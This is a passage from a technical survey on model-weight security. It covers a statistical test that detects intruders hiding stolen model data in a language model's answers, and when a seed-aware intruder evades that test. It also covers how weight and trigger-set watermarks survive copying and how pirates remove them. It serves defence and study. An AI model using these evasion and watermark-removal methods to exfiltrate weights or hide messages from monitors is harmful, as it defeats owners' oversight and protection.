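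*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding seldom causes, and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is an upper estimate of how often genuine answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. With *q* at 0.1 and λ at 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If a tenth of genuine answers contain such a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 · 5.5 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. By a standard theorem, it then has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the test runs. An intruder who causes mismatches more often makes the score climb, and four in a row from the start would take it to 915.

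The real test averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, including 0.5% for errors in estimating *q*. This guarantee holds only while customers' prompts, the model and the equipment remain similar to those the owner used to estimate *q*, when the servers were known to be clean.

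Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four open models, with 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers per model. Genuine answers never set off the alarm. When the intruder didn't know the seed, the test detected every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers. They also tried the token-by-token rule from 2025, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. It missed all of these attacks and raised false alarms on nearly every genuine sequence, though Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using it that way.

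An intruder who knows the seed is much harder to detect. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught every sequence that carried 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none, even at 0.030. The second model produces more mismatches without any tampering, and these hide the ones the intruder causes. At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder who altered a terabyte of text every day would need about a year and a half to send a one-terabyte model. That delay is long enough to be useful to the owner, although compressing the model would shorten it.

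None of this does much to protect small secrets. By the worst-case estimate in the text-compression post, an intruder could send a 100-megabyte set of LoRA weights in 2.4 hours from a site with a gigabyte of traffic a day. An encryption key is far smaller, and a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the model from a less secure site needs only the key to decrypt it.

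## Which watermarks survive which kind of copying?

An owner who finds a suspicious model for sale usually doesn't know how the seller made it. It could be the owner's file, a compressed version of that file, a network rebuilt from queries, or a surrogate. Whether it still carries a watermark depends on which of these it is and on whether the owner put the mark in the weights or in the answers to secret inputs.

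### A message in the weights

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method for writing a message into a network's parameters. The owner averages all the filters in one convolutional layer into a single filter and lists its weights, which cover every input channel, as a vector *w*. The owner also draws a secret matrix *X* of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies *w* by row *j*, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

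Training has to push each total to the correct side of zero, so Uchida and colleagues add a penalty to the network's ordinary training error *E*₀:

*E* = *E*₀ − λ Σⱼ [ *b*ⱼ log *y*ⱼ + (1 − *b*ⱼ) log(1 − *y*ⱼ) ],  where *y*ⱼ = σ(Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ)

Here *b*ⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, as in logistic regression. If the bit should be 1, its penalty is −log *y*ⱼ, which is close to zero only when the total is well above zero. λ sets how much the message counts compared with the task. *X* never changes during training, and *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the secret key.

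Embedding a watermark in the weights while training the network on its task reduces accuracy very little, because a large network has many equally good settings of its weights. Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into a layer whose 36,864 weights average down to 576 values. The network's error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the watermark. Writing the message into a finished network, without also training it on the task, raised the error to 10.57%.

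An unmarked network should match about half the bits by chance, and the one tested had a bit error rate of 53%. Its chance of matching all 256 bits is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, as long as the owner fixed the key and the message before seeing the network.

### Why the order of the neurons matters

Take a layer with two filters, A and B, each with one weight for each of four incoming channels.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
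|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Filter B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Average (*w*) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

If the rows of the key are (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1), the totals are 1.4, 0.4 and −0.2, so the message is 110. The next table shows what happens to the message when someone reorders or rescales neurons and adjusts the neighbouring layers to match, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

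| Change | *w* | Totals | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4 | 1.4, 0.4, −0.2 | 110 |
| Swap filters A and B | 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4 | 1.4, 0.4, −0.2 | 110 |
| Swap channels 1 and 2, and channels 3 and 4 | −0.3, 0.5, −0.4, 0.2 | −1.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 011 |
| Make the neuron behind channel 1 ten times stronger | 0.05, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4 | 0.95, −0.05, 0.25 | 101 |
| Make filter A ten times stronger | 3.65, −0.75, 1.55, −3.1 | 9.05, 4.45, 0.25 | 111 |

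Uchida and colleagues average over a layer's filters because the filters have no fixed order. But the order of the incoming channels depends on how the neurons in the previous layer are arranged, and averaging doesn't protect the watermark against reordering those neurons or against rescaling.

### Answers to secret inputs

A trigger-set watermark is read from a network's outputs, so it doesn't depend on where any parameter is stored. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images unrelated to the network's task and gave each a random label, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour. They mixed two of these images into every training batch until the network had memorised them all. The owner can then send the images to a suspected service and count how often it returns the secret labels, without seeing any parameters.

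The marked networks gave all 100 secret answers, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than half a percentage point. Unmarked networks gave 7 of the answers when there were 10 possible labels, 1 when there were 100 and none when there were 1,000.

Because the labels are random, the chance that an innocent model passes is easy to calculate. With ten classes, it matches each label with a probability of 0.1, so the probability of at least *k* matches in 100 is

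Σ C(100, *i*) · 0.1^*i* · 0.9^(100 − *i*), for *i* from *k* to 100

where C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 100. This gives about 4% for 16 matches, one in 40 million for 30, and 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸ for 90. An owner can therefore make a strong case even if most of the triggers have stopped working. (Adi and colleagues also print a formula for the smallest safe number of images, but it gives a negative number for ordinary values, so the sum above is a better guide.)

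The calculation fails if the owner chooses the labels after looking at the suspect's answers. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which hides the images and labels but prevents anyone from changing them later.

Other triggers make the odds of a false claim harder to know. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, use pictures very close to the boundary between two classes and train the network to label them correctly. They assume that an innocent network gets each one right half the time, so with 100 pictures they accept fewer than 42 mistakes as proof. But a good innocent network may beat that rate. When Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, measured unmarked ImageNet classifiers, they had to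 require 72% correct answers to keep false claims at 5%.

### Exact, compressed and partial copies

An exact copy keeps both weight and trigger watermarks, because nothing in it has changed. Exact copies include leaked files, unprotected models taken from apps, and weights recorded on their way to a GPU. The owner must have marked that particular version, though, and needs access to the pirate's parameters to read a weight watermark. If the pirate offers the model only through an API, the owner can check only the triggers.

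DAWN, one of the eleven designs that Lukas and colleagues tested, is an exception because it never marks the network itself, so a stolen copy of the file carries no DAWN watermark. Instead, the server gives random labels to a small share of queries and records them, so that a surrogate trained on the answers learns the false labels.

Copies made from power or electromagnetic measurements keep the neurons in order and close to their original scale, but many weights are slightly wrong. A mark like Uchida's should survive this, because each bit depends on the total of many weights. In the example above, the third total is −0.2 across four weights, so errors smaller than 0.05 per weight can't change the bit. This is only a prediction, since the published measurement attacks didn't include reading a watermark from the copies. A message hidden in the last digits of each weight would disappear,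 and even the 8-bit rounding common in phone apps would erase it.

There is more evidence on compression. Uchida and colleagues could still read all 256 bits of their watermark after setting the smallest 65% of the marked layer's weights to zero, and misread only two bits at 80%. They didn't test rounding, which they expected to do less damage. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) reports that its watermark survives rounding because the method reads the message from the weights' signs, which rounding preserves. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who compresses the model much further, to about one bit per weight, and then trains it more. These tests don't show how much of a watermark would remain after that.

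If a pirate copies only some layers and retrains the rest, a weight watermark survives only if it is in a copied layer. An owner who shields a few layers in a trusted execution environment should therefore put the watermark in the unshielded layers, because those are the ones the pirate will keep.

It is harder to predict whether triggers survive here, because they can depend on the whole network. Adi and colleagues replaced the last layer of their networks with random weights and retrained it, which is roughly what a pirate who had copied all the other layers would do. Networks that had learned the triggers from the start of training still gave the secret answers to nearly all of them. If a pirate had to replace more layers, the copy would probably give fewer of the secret answers.

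### Copies rebuilt from queries

Query attacks don't recover the neurons' original order or scale, so there is no reason to expect a message like Uchida's to survive them, as the example shows.

Researchers have tested the effect of order separately by shuffling the neurons of existing networks. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, marked the second and third layers of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with four schemes, including Uchida's. After the shuffle, none of the schemes could verify ownership in any of 1,000 trials. Lukas and colleagues also tried shuffling but found that it defeated only DeepSigns, which stores its message in the outputs of hidden neurons. The results may differ because the two studies moved different neurons. In Li and colleagues' test, shuffling the second layer would also have changed the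 order of the third layer's inputs, which averaging doesn't protect against.

The owner can sometimes undo the shuffling of neurons. Li and colleagues create 160 inputs, each of which makes every neuron in the marked layer output either about 0 or about 2.5. A neuron's pattern of outputs across all 160 inputs identifies it, even if up to 40% of the values are wrong. In ResNet-18, putting the neurons back in order raised successful verification from 0% to between 95% and 99%, depending on the scheme.

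With a real query-built copy, the owner would also have to restore the scale of each neuron. This should be possible because the ratios between a neuron's weights survive, but Li and colleagues did not test it. An owner who can match hundreds of the copy's neurons one by one with the original's would have good evidence of copying even before reading any watermark.

Other watermarks are designed from the start so that the message does not depend on order or scale. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) stores the message in certain frequency components of the filters and reports 100% detection after random reordering. That test shuffled the marked module's own filters, the easier case in the example above.

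Triggers should do better, because an exactly equivalent copy must also give the secret answers. But real copies are only approximate, and their errors may affect the triggers. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, found that stamped trigger images activated fewer neurons in a small digit classifier than ordinary digits did, and different ones. Ito and colleagues showed that query attacks have most trouble finding neurons that rarely switch. If a trigger depends on such a neuron, a copy could be correct on nearly every input and still miss the trigger. Jia and colleagues left functionally equivalent extraction out of their tests because it needs so many queries, so this remains a guess.

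### Why surrogates forget the triggers

A surrogate doesn't inherit a weight watermark. It could learn the secret answers, but only if something in its training data points to them.

Jia and colleagues explain the problem with a tiny network. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 when their sum is more than 1. The owner adds a trigger: whenever *x*₂ is −1, which never happens in ordinary use, the answer should also be 1. The marked network answers 1 if this score is positive:

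ReLU(*x*₁) + 2 · ReLU(*x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂ + 2) + 1

For ordinary inputs the score equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which is correct. With the trigger it equals *x*₁, so the answer is 1. A pirate who queries only ordinary inputs ends up with a surrogate whose score is

0.96 · ReLU(*x*₁) + 1.08 · ReLU(*x*₂) − 1

The surrogate does the task almost perfectly. But when *x*₂ is −1, its score is at most −0.04, so it answers 0. This removes the watermark even if the pirate doesn't know it exists.

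Experiments with real classifiers support this. Lukas and colleagues found that almost none of the eleven designs survived when a surrogate was trained. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested triggers unlike the ordinary data on four data sets and several types of model, including neural networks. The surrogates copied the task well, but none gave the secret answers more often than chance.

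A pirate who lacks suitable pictures and has to generate them may accidentally copy more of the watermark. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, tested an attack that generates its queries with a second network, and ordinary stamped triggers still worked on 85% of attempts against the resulting CIFAR-10 surrogates. Perhaps the generated pictures fall in the same regions of input space as the triggers. The attack took 20 million queries, which would cost $20,000 at the tenth of a cent per query that Yu and colleagues paid, compared with $50 for the 50,000 queries of an ordinary surrogate.

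### Marks designed to survive imitation

Entangled Watermarks, the design by Jia and colleagues, makes the network use the same neurons for the triggers as for ordinary data. The owner stamps a small pattern on pictures of one class and labels them as another, say 1s labelled as 9s. During training, the owner measures how well the network's internal values mix the stamped 1s with real 9s:

SNNL = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ Σ e^(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖²/*T*) / Σ e^(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖²/*T*) ]

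The *x*s are the values inside one layer for *N* pictures. The upper sum covers the other pictures *j* from the same group as picture *i*, and the lower sum covers all pictures *k* except *i*. *T* sets how much distant pictures count. This measure, the soft nearest neighbour loss, is low when the two groups form separate clusters and high when they overlap. The network is trained to raise this value, so a pirate who copies how it recognises a 9 should also copy some of its response to the stamp.

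Jia and colleagues' watermark partly survives in surrogates. Across six combinations of data and network, the surrogates gave the secret answer to 38.39% of triggers on average, after subtracting the rate for unmarked networks. With ordinary triggers, the figure was 5.77%. The best result was 66% on handwritten digits, and the worst was 19% on CIFAR-10, where even the marked original reached only 26%. Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership of a surrogate with 95% confidence, even at the lowest rate. The watermark reduced accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average and by about three in the worst case.

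Lukas and colleagues confirmed that this mark survives when the pirate trains a surrogate from scratch, but not when the pirate starts from a network already trained on other pictures. That is a serious weakness because starting from a trained network, as *CloudLeak* did, also takes fewer resources.

T2S, short for "Tuning to Survive", rehearses the theft. Mei and colleagues keep two networks, the owner's, with parameters θ_T, and a simulated stolen one, with parameters θ_S. The simulated thief takes a small training step to imitate the owner's answers on ordinary pictures:

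θ_S ← θ_S − λ · ∂*L*_imitation/∂θ_S

The new θ_S now depends on θ_T, because the thief learned from the owner's answers. The method tests the thief on the triggers and calculates how a small change to the owner's network would have made the thief answer them better. It then updates the owner's network:

θ_T ← θ_T − μ · (∂*L*_trigger/∂θ_T + α · ∂*L*_task/∂θ_T)

*L*_trigger is the thief's error on the triggers, *L*_task is the owner's error on ordinary pictures, and α sets the balance between them. μ and λ are step sizes. After three passes through the data, an imitator can learn the secret answers from the owner's ordinary ones.

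For CIFAR-10, the triggers are 500 pictures of trucks, all labelled "frog", with an added pattern that makes a network classify them even more strongly as trucks. Unmarked networks labelled them "frog" only 0.3% of the time. The table shows how often surrogates did so in Mei and colleagues' tests.

| Data set | What the API returned | Ordinary stamped triggers | Entangled Watermarks | T2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
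| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 1.2% | 15.0% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 34.7% | 50.8% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels only | 0% | 3.6% | 68.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Probabilities | 1.1% | 43.8% | 93.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Labels only | 0% | 10.4% | 90.4% |

At 0.6%, an owner who relied on Entangled Watermarks couldn't claim anything. T2S kept most of its mark in every test and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a percentage point. It also worked when the pirate used a different type of network (81% to 85% for two transformer-based designs) or queried with images from another dataset. It did less well when the surrogate also learned from correct labels (74% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100), so a pirate with some labelled data of their own would weaken the mark without trying to.

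These are the inventors' own results, on small pictures, and earlier designs looked better in their inventors' tests than in later tests. For example, in *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a comparison of attacks and defences for networks that classify items by their links to one another, one trigger watermark reached 70% in surrogates when the pirate used the same architecture and the most favourable way of training. Such success did not carry over to other extraction attacks in the benchmark.

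*Class-feature Watermark* (2025) sets a more useful standard. It assumes that the pirate may train a surrogate or download the model illegally, and it counts accusing an innocent model as a failure. This standard suits an owner who doesn't know how the seller got the model. The owner could also combine watermark designs, such as a message in the weights for stolen files and T2S triggers for surrogates.

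### Routes and designs compared

The table assumes that the pirate does not try to remove the mark. "Tested" means somebody measured the mark after this kind of copying or a close simulation of it. "Argued" means the result follows from how the copy and the mark work.

| Copy | Uchida's weight watermark | Adi's trigger set | Entangled Watermarks and T2S | DAWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (leaked files, app files, recorded hardware traffic) | Survives | Survives | Survive | Absent |
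| Approximate (power and electromagnetic measurements) | Should survive (argued) | Should survive (argued) | Should survive (argued) | Absent |
| Compressed | Survives 65% pruning (tested) | Should survive mild compression (argued) | T2S survives 50% pruning and 4-bit rounding (tested) | Absent |
| Partial, with the other layers retrained | Survives if the pirate copied the marked layer (argued) | Survives a new last layer (tested) | Unknown | Absent, unless the new layers learn from the API |
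| Functionally equivalent (query attacks) | Unreadable until the owner restores the neurons' order (tested) and scale (argued) | Should mostly survive (argued) | Should mostly survive (argued) | Unknown |
| Surrogate | Disappears (tested) | Mostly disappears (tested) | Entangled Watermarks survives in part, T2S mostly (tested) | Survives on CIFAR-10 unless the pirate averages answers to altered versions of each picture (tested) |

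## Can a pirate who holds every parameter remove the watermark?

A pirate with a full-parameter copy can alter it before selling it. Some alterations take seconds and need no data, while others require so much training that the pirate might as well build a new network.

### Marks that sit beside the network

The easiest attack is to delete the watermark. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) attaches a small signature-checking program to an image classifier. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. To test a suspicious service, the owner sends pictures with valid signatures, and the program replaces the classifier's answers with secret labels. In a CIFAR-10 test, the model gave the secret label for all 100 pictures with valid signatures and for only 14 without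 them.

Ngo and colleagues prove that this watermark survives any change to the classifier's parameters. The proof is simple because the checking program doesn't use those parameters, but it holds only if the program stays in place. A pirate who has the whole model can delete the program and keep the classifier, which works as well as before. Ngo and colleagues claim protection only against people who can query the model but not see inside it. But they describe theft by malware or an insider, and such a thief would have the files.

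The same weakness affects a watermark that a company adds while choosing each token of a language model's answer. The parameters only supply the probabilities, and separate software chooses the token, so a pirate who has the parameters can run them with ordinary software that adds no watermark. Removing a watermark can take effort or harm the model's performance only if the mark is in the parameters that the network uses for its task.

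### Neurons that cancel out

Even a mark in those parameters can be easy to hide. Reordering and rescaling neurons is enough to scramble a message like Uchida's, as the previous section showed. Yan and colleagues also add "dummy neurons", which change the size of each layer but not the network's output. Of the three kinds, the crudest has outgoing weights of zero, which an owner can easily spot, but the other two have ordinary-looking weights.

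The first is a clique, a group of neurons with identical incoming weights and biases. They all produce the same output *g* for any input. If their outgoing weights are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the group adds this to the next layer:

*v*₁*g* + *v*₂*g* + … + *v*ₙ*g* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) · *g*

The pirate picks all but the last weight at random and chooses the last so that all the weights add up to zero. The group then contributes nothing, whatever the input.

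The second is a split, in which the pirate replaces one of the owner's neurons, with outgoing weight *w*, by several copies whose outgoing weights add up to *w*. Together the copies contribute *w* · *g*, as the original neuron did. In both cases the next layer receives the same totals as before, so every later layer and the final output stay the same.

The pirate then rescales the neurons and shuffles them. Take the network from the first section, 3 · ReLU(2*x* + 1) + 5 · ReLU(−*x* + 4). After adding a clique of two neurons and splitting the first neuron in two, the file might look like this:

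| Weight in | Bias | Weight out | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Clique |
| 1 | 0.5 | −8 | Split from the first neuron |
| −1 | 4 | 5 | The owner's second neuron |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | Clique |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | Split from the first neuron |

It still gives 24 for *x* = 1 and 30 for *x* = −2, as the original did.

In a deep network, the pirate adds dummy neurons to the last hidden layer first and works backwards. Dummy neurons in an earlier layer send later layers random signals that cancel out, so the members of a clique in a later layer no longer have matching incoming weights. The pirate can also enlarge the small grids of weights in convolutional layers, again with values that cancel out.

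All this takes no training, but a heavily disguised network is slower to run because it has more weights. If the pirate adds a share α of new neurons to every hidden layer, the number of weights between two such layers grows by a factor of (1 + α)². That is about 10% more weights for α = 5% and four times as many for α = 100%.

### What happened to nine watermarks

Yan and colleagues tested nine published schemes. Five store the message in weights or in the pattern of pruned weights. Two store it in the values that hidden neurons produce for certain inputs. The other two use "passports", secret inputs that set some of the network's scale parameters, so the network works properly only with the right passport.

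Eight of the nine watermarks couldn't be checked on the altered networks because the layers had the wrong size. Yan and colleagues therefore added a repair step that discards the neurons with the smallest weights until the size is right. They also rescaled the error rates so that a watermark counts as removed above 50%. The table gives the error rates stated in the text of their paper, followed by the rates after a better repair.

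| Scheme | Where the message is | Error after the attack | Error after removing the dummy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | Weights | over 50% | 53.0% |
| RIGA | Weights | in a chart only | 54.8% |
| IPR-GAN | Scale parameters | at least 44% | 62.4% |
| Greedy Residuals | Weights | 57.6% | 51.8% |
| Lottery | Pattern of pruned weights | still readable | 54.5% |
| DeepSigns | Hidden values | 47.6% | 52.7% |
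| IPR-IC | Hidden values | 52.6% to 57.0% | 53.8% |
| DeepIPR | Passport | 51.3% | 57.4% |
| Passport-Aware | Passport | in a chart only | 54.6% |

The two rates below 50% are probably raw rates, whose cut-offs are about 42% and 43%. None of the networks lost any accuracy. For most schemes, adding less than 5% more neurons was enough. With DeepIPR, the message "this is my signature" turned into a string of random symbols.

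Lottery is an exception to the paper's main claim. It hides a QR code, which tolerates some damage, and the code was still readable once the layers were the right size. Its designers could fix the size problem by making the code reader accept layers of a different size.

### Can the owner undo it?

An owner who knows the method can find the dummy neurons. In the example, the two clique neurons have proportional incoming weights and biases, (1, 2) and (2, 4). When the owner converts both neurons to the same scale, their outgoing weights become 4 and −4, which sum to zero, so the owner deletes both neurons. The owner merges the two split neurons into one with an incoming weight of 1, a bias of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 6. In a deep network, the owner has to start at the first layer, because merging its neurons makes those in the next layer proportional again.

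Yan and colleagues propose this repair against their own attack, but it only partly works. The repaired network has the right number of neurons, but their scale and order are still unknown. In the example, the owner's file had 2, 1 and 3 where the repaired one has 1, 0.5 and 6. That is why the errors in the last column of the table stay between 52% and 62%. If the owner has the original model, they can compare it with the repaired one, restore the scale and order, and read the watermark.

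*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* presents a more general repair tool called CANON. It runs test inputs through the suspicious network to find neurons that switch on for the same inputs and give proportional outputs. It then merges these neurons and corrects every later layer that uses them, which matters in modern networks because one layer may feed several others. The paper reports 100% recovery for the same nine schemes on four kinds of image network, trained on handwritten digits.

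CANON can delete dummy neurons without the original network. But the stricter of the paper's two tests of success compares the repaired weights with the original's, allowing for differences in order and scale. Passing it shows that an owner with the original could align the two networks, but not that the owner could read an order-dependent message without it. So the results seem compatible with what Yan and colleagues found.

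The practical question is whether the person checking the watermark may use the original model. Yan and colleagues say watermarking protocols commonly assume the checker can't, while the CANON paper says the original is typically available. The second assumption seems more realistic for most disputes, since an owner would normally have kept the model. The owner might be reluctant to show it to an outside expert, but the expert will need access to the pirate's parameters anyway.

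### Lining up the neurons first

If the original is available, alignment works well against attacks that only rearrange the network. Li and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, identifies neurons by their responses to special inputs. *Find the Lady* (2023) instead compares the neurons' weights by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of weights point in the same direction, regardless of scale. This method put every neuron back in place in nine networks, including an object detector and a video compressor, when the neurons had only been shuffled. Uchida's watermark was then readable again.

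Two papers found the same for less common kinds of model. *MeMark* (2026) marks spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Shuffling the neurons made the key useless, but matching them by their responses brought the bit error rate down to 3.1% or less, even when the attacker had also pruned or further trained the network. *HDMark* (2026) deals with classifiers that compare an encoded input with one stored pattern per class. A pirate who scrambles the patterns must scramble the encoder in the same way or the classifier will stop working, so the owner can use the encoder to work out how to undo the change. Undoing it restored verification to 100% for one of the designs tested.

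Some tools compare hidden neurons without using a watermark. Yan and colleagues tried their attack on one of these, DeepJudge, and report that the attack failed, but their measurements are mixed. Zero-weight neurons and cliques pushed all four of DeepJudge's distance measures past the limit for calling a network a copy. After splits, all four stayed within the limit once the layer sizes matched.

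A pirate has to change what the neurons compute to defeat alignment, which usually means training. Training-free attacks on weight watermarks are therefore mainly a problem for owners whose checking procedure requires a fixed layout.

### Refusing the owner's questions

Changing the layout doesn't affect a trigger-set watermark, because the outputs stay the same. A pirate who offers the model only through an API can instead try to recognise the owner's test queries. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, trained small detectors to distinguish ordinary photographs from abstract or computer-altered pictures, using the stolen network's layers to analyse them. When a detector flags a query as suspicious, the service returns a random label. Each round of training took less than two seconds on a laptop, and the detectors were right 93% to 96% of the time.

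Hitaj and Mancini conclude that the few triggers the detector misses would not alarm the owner, but this depends on the number of labels. Suppose the detector catches 95 of 100 triggers and the service answers those with random labels. With ten possible labels, the owner gets the secret answer about 15 times, 5 from the missed triggers and 9 or 10 from random labels that happen to match. An innocent network would do at least as well about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of piracy. With 1,000 labels, the owner gets only about five matches, but the chance of an innocent network doing as well is roughly one in 14 million. The networks behind these detectors had 1,000 labels. The pirate's customers would also notice if the service gave random answers to several per cent of ordinary photographs.

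Hitaj and Mancini's other attack needs several stolen models. The pirate's service runs each query through all of them and returns the most common answer, so one model's secret label is usually outvoted. With seven models that classify digits, the owners could confirm 25.5% of their triggers on average, and with three, 34%. Each network had only ten triggers, so the evidence was weak. If the same share held for 100 triggers, an owner would get about 25 matches, which would happen by chance about once in 75,000 tries. An owner can therefore weaken this attack by using more triggers.

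Triggers that look like ordinary inputs are harder for a pirate to detect and refuse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven watermark designs on five image datasets, for a total of 55 marked networks. The detector identified triggers with at least 85% accuracy for 38 of them. It did much worse on most networks whose triggers were ordinary pictures with wrong labels, with accuracy as low as 55.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

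### Pruning, further training and distillation

The remaining attacks change the network itself and need data. Lee and colleagues gave their pirate half of the test set for each task, but none of the owner's training data or triggers. They counted an attack as successful only if the network lost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

Pruning was the weakest attack, bringing the share of secret answers below 80% in only seven of the 55 networks. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network on ordinary pictures, did so in 36, and distillation into a fresh network in 26. Distillation often failed on the tasks with the most labels because the new network lost too much accuracy.

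These pirates knew the model had a watermark but not which kind. Lee and colleagues also tested an adaptive pirate who knows the watermark's design. This pirate trains a second network to produce imitation triggers, gives them random labels and adds them to the training data. Building the imitations takes 3 to 12 minutes per class, so a ten-class task takes at most two hours. The table shows how many secret answers survived on CIFAR-10.

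| Triggers | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Adaptive fine-tuning | Distillation | Adaptive distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures (Adi and colleagues) | 100% | 60% | 54% | 24% | 27% |
| Ordinary pictures with added noise | 100% | 99% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Pictures from another data set | 100% | 99% | 17% | 95% | 9% |
| DeepSigns, trigger version | 100% | 8% | 12% | 6% | 11% |

Noise triggers survived fine-tuning almost perfectly when the pirate didn't know to look for them, but nearly all of them failed when the pirate did. A designer who tests only against a pirate without this knowledge could easily overestimate how well the watermark resists removal.

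Lee and colleagues conclude that all eleven designs are broken. This seems too harsh for some of them, because whether a watermark counts as broken depends on how many secret answers the owner needs to match. Adi's watermark fails at a threshold of 80% after ordinary fine-tuning, which left 60 matches out of 100. But with ten labels, chance would produce only about 10 matches, so 60 is still overwhelming evidence. Distillation weakened the evidence more but didn't remove the watermark, since 24 matches remained and the odds of getting that many by chance are about one in 25,000.

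### An attack on entangled triggers

The entanglement that helps Entangled Watermarks and similar designs survive in surrogates also protects them from many removal attacks, because erasing the watermark harms the model's performance on its task. *Class-feature Watermark* (AAAI 2026) presents WRK, an attack that gets around this protection.

Because a trigger in these designs is an altered picture with a different label, the network must have a boundary between the two versions, close to the ordinary picture. WRK scrambles such regions without knowing where the triggers are. The pirate takes some ordinary pictures, adds strong noise calculated to push the network towards a wrong answer, and gives the results random labels. The pirate then trains the network on these and on clean pictures, and minimises

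*L* = *L*_labels + α⟨θ, θ₀⟩

*L*_labels is the error on the labels, θ holds the weights of the last layer, θ₀ holds that layer's initial weights, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The product ⟨θ, θ₀⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point the same way, so the second term pushes the last layer away from its initial weights.

With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, WRK gave these results:

| Watermark | Secret answers from unmarked networks | Before WRK | After WRK | Accuracy before and after |
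|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled Watermarks | 17.5% | 99.9% | 8.8% | 92.0%, 91.4% |
| Margin-based | 10.0% | 100% | 4.0% | 73.8%, 82.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 1.0% | 96.5% | 7.6% | 85.9%, 85.5% |
| Blend | 1.5% | 100% | 9.8% | 93.6%, 92.4% |
| Class-feature | 12.0% | 100% | 96.7% | 93.3%, 92.0% |

None of the eight older removal methods in the comparison worked against every watermark. The paper's tables show that WRK reduced only two of the four older marks below the level of an unmarked network, although its text says that WRK did this to all four. A network marked with MEA-Defender still gave the secret answer 7.6% of the time, compared with 1% for an unmarked one. With 300 triggers, that would be about 23 matches instead of three, which could still be useful evidence.

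The last row is the paper's own design. The owner makes its triggers by giving pictures from many unrelated classes the same secret label, so they aren't altered versions of ordinary pictures and don't have the boundary that WRK attacks. Training also keeps the triggers close together inside the network, so an attack that moves them tends to move them together. The owner counts an answer as a match if it is either the secret label or the label that most triggers move to after an attack.

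Counting two labels makes false matches more likely, especially if the owner chooses the second after seeing the answers. According to the paper, the second label is predictable, so the owner should commit to it before seeing them.

The design also did fairly well when the pirate trained a surrogate and then applied WRK to it. The abstract reports that at least 70.15% of the secret answers survived, though one surrogate in the results kept only 64.67%. Unmarked networks gave 7% to 15%, so even 64.67% is a strong result. A harder test would use a pirate who knows the design, collects unrelated pictures and trains the network to give them scattered labels.

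Making triggers hard to remove can also harm the owner's customers. *Reliable Model Watermarking*, by Hongyu Zhu, Liang and colleagues, argues that wrongly labelled triggers create shortcuts in the network, which attackers can use to make it misclassify other pictures. The paper proposes using difficult artificial pictures with correct labels instead. The owner then tests whether the suspicious model is unusually good at classifying these pictures, rather than looking for unusual mistakes.

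### Language models

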